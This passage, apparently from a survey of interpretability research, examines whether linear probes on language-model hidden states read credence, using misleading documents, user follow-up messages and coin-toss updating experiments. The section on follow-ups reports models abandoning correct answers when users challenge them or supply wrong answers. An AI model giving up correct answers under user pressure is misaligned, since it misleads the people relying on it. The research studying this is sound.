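The models also did not make full use of the information the probes decoded about the opponent's behaviour. In about 95% of the games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Steering along the probe's direction brought the model's play closer to the intended behaviour in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the decoded beliefs affect action only weakly. They define a belief as the most accurate information a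 linear probe can decode, which they say need not be a belief in the philosophical sense.

### True, false and irrelevant documents

Misleading evidence is a better test of whether a probe reads credence or predicts accuracy than supporting evidence, which usually also makes the question easier. If a document correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, both kinds of probe should give the answer "Canberra" a higher score. But if the document wrongly names Sydney and the model then answers "Sydney" with high credence, a probe that reads credence should give that answer a high score, while a good predictor of accuracy should give it a low one.

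*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) created the conditions for this test by giving six models trivia questions with documents that supported the right answer, altered versions that named a wrong answer, or documents written for other questions. Accuracy was 44% to 75% without a document, 82% to 91% with a correct one and 30% to 41% with a false one. Irrelevant documents lowered accuracy in every model, by 2 to 15 percentage points. Text that has no bearing on the question therefore affects the models' answers, not just their probe scores.

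The researchers trained classifiers on hidden states to predict correctness, but only for prompts without documents. Running these classifiers on the false-document prompts would show whether their scores rise with the model's trust in the document or fall with the model's accuracy. The researchers used other measures to test the effect of documents, on four of the models. The right answer had a higher output probability with the correct document than with the false one in 85% of cases. But when the models were asked how confident they were in their own answers, they reported higher confidence with the correct document in only 20% of cases.

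Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail to express a difference that their internals reflect, but the low 20% figure gives little reason to think that the models' stated confidence conflicts with their credences. The two measures concern different propositions. Suppose someone trusts whatever document she is given, and one document says the answer is Canberra while another says it is Sydney. Her credence in "Canberra" will differ greatly depending on which one she reads, but she will be equally confident in the answer she gives. The 20% figure also counts equal ratings as failures, and models often give the same high number for many answers.

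### Asking again, agreeing and supplying an answer

Tran trained a correctness probe on first answers, froze it, and tracked its output as users added information. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions. Tran separated each follow-up message into a speech act, such as agreeing or asking again, and any answer the user supplied.

The model first got 119 of the questions right and 81 wrong. Asking again corrected none of the 81. Challenging the model without naming another answer corrected 12 but made it abandon 71 right answers. Stating the right answer without a challenge corrected 57, and stating a plausible wrong answer in the same way made the model abandon 77 right ones. Whether the model moved towards the truth therefore depended almost entirely on the answer the user supplied.

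The table shows the average change in four signals between the first and second answers. Output probability here is an average over the answer's tokens, and self-judgement is the probability the model assigns to its answer being true.

| User's message | Verbal confidence | Output probability | Probe | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
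| Challenges, supplies a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Challenges, supplies the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

A user's agreement with an answer is at least weak evidence for it, while a request to repeat the answer is not. Yet every signal changed by almost the same amount after either message. The model might reasonably give no weight to the user's opinion, but then neither message should raise its credence.

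The probe's score rose most clearly for wrong answers that the model kept, by 0.38 on average after the model was asked again. That figure exaggerates the effect because Tran had trained the probe on the same questions. The probe fitted them almost perfectly, so scores for wrong answers started near 0 and had little room to fall. When Tran tested the probe on held-out questions, the rise was still 0.32, both after asking again and after agreement. Scores from probes trained on shuffled labels never rose as much, so a general drift in the hidden states doesn't explain the result.

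Asking a question twice raised the probe's score for wrong answers by 0.32, though repetition alone shouldn't raise credence that much. Despite the higher scores, when a later message told the model to abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of the wrong answers it had kept, compared with 62% of the right ones. This is evidence against the possibility that the model had become surer of its wrong answers by repeating them, as people sometimes may.

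Other results fit the credence reading better. When the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one that the user had supplied, the probe's score rose by 0.64, as we would expect if the model was unsure of its first answer and then accepted the correction. When the model gave up a right answer under pressure from the user, the probe's score fell by 0.35 and the model's self-judgement fell by 0.85, so the model had apparently given in without being persuaded. However, the score from a probe that predicts truth would also change in these directions, and both probe figures come from questions in the probe's training data.

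Even the main finding doesn't generalise well. On held-out questions, Llama-3-8B's score rose less when it repeated an error, by 0.20 after asking again and 0.12 after agreement, and the pattern did not hold in four other models. Qwen2-7B's rises were too small to distinguish from zero, and the scores for Mistral-7B and Phi-4 fell. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell by 0.10 after asking again and rose by 0.12 after agreement. A credence might well move as Llama-3-8B's score did, but the result comes from that one model and a small set of questions.

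### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two beliefs can have the same strength now and still respond differently to new evidence. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If both started out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, each should expect heads on the next toss with probability

p = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

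This gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the first person and 21/42 = 0.5 for the second. Both then see 12 heads in 16 new tosses. The first should raise their estimate to 14/20 = 0.70, but the second only to 33/58 ≈ 0.57.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They didn't use correctness probes. They read the models' outputs, and in some experiments steered the hidden states first. To estimate weight, they gave a model evidence with various shares of heads, π, then added m new tosses with a share κ, and fitted the final prediction:

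prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

weight = m × a / S

Here a is the influence of the old evidence, S is the influence of the new evidence, and c is a constant. For the person with 40 tosses who sees 16 more, a is 40/58 and S is 16/58, so the weight is 16 × 40/16 = 40, which correctly matches the number of old tosses. The weight stays the same if a model's answers are all compressed towards 0.5, because this reduces a and S by the same factor.

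The researchers presented 64 coin tosses either as a record of every outcome or as a summary of the counts. Both formats contain the same evidence about the coin, so both should have a weight of 64. In nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight was 20 to 53 for records and 9 to 151 for summaries. The weight also depended on whether the researchers asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. The table shows five of the larger models.

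| Model | Record, 100 tosses | Summary, 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Written reasoning brought the weights closer to 64, but increasing model size did not. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and the weight was 58 to 67 for both forms of evidence.

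Li and colleagues propose that the models work out their answer afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. In one test, they stopped tokens after a 64-toss record from attending to its first 48 outcomes in Llama-3.1-8B. The record's influence on the current prediction fell to 34% of its usual size and its weight to 29%, even though the model had processed the last 16 outcomes with access to all the earlier ones. This contrasts with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 27B computes a confidence signal right after its answer and retrieves it later, so a model may store some evaluations and recompute others.

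A belief produced by steering can also be easier for new evidence to change than the same belief formed from real data. Adding a vector made two models with 8 billion parameters predict as if they had seen a different share of heads. After 16 new coin tosses, the models kept at most 12% and 24% of the change, compared with 42% and 43% when real toss records had caused it. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered change in place, so the new evidence must have removed most of it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered change lasted at least as well as one caused by real records. An experiment that steers decoded confidence and measures only the next decision would not detect differences in how well the change lasts.

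A single decoded confidence can't show the weight of evidence behind it, since 0.5 is the right value after both 2 tosses and 40. The wrong weight therefore shows that the model would revise its credence inconsistently, depending on how the prompt presents the evidence, but the model's current value may still be a credence. Researchers could look for the same problem in correctness probes by finding two prompts with equal decoded confidence but different amounts of evidence, then adding the same new fact to both.

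### Whether poor updating rules out credence

People also update badly, but we still say they have degrees of belief. As Li and colleagues note, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much evidence there is. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people and two language models on a task that asked for a prior, a likelihood and a revised probability. Both the people and the models departed from Bayes' rule, but came fairly close to it.

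This is a good reply to the results on the size of updates. Someone who moves from 0.30 to 0.45 when she should reach 0.63 has still become more confident for a good reason. We would call her cautious or stubborn, and we can't describe her mistake without saying that she has a credence. The same is true of someone who gives a summary more weight than the record behind it.

The reply is weaker when adding random characters to the prompt changes the decoded confidence as much as adding a relevant premise, or when the confidence rises just because a user asks again. Irrelevant things sometimes sway people too, but a value that rarely responded differently to reasons and noise would do little to explain people's behaviour. Calling that value a credence would then be misleading, even if it predicted accuracy well in ordinary prompts.

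When decoded confidence changes as it shouldn't, the fault may lie in the model or in the probe. Suppose adding a line of random characters to the prompt lowers the decoded confidence in an answer from 0.9 to 0.6. If the model also declines to answer more often, its credence may have fallen, though for a bad reason. If its decisions don't change, the characters have probably disturbed only the probe's reading. Researchers could make the same comparison with real evidence by checking whether decoded confidence predicts both how much the model's decisions change and how much they should change.
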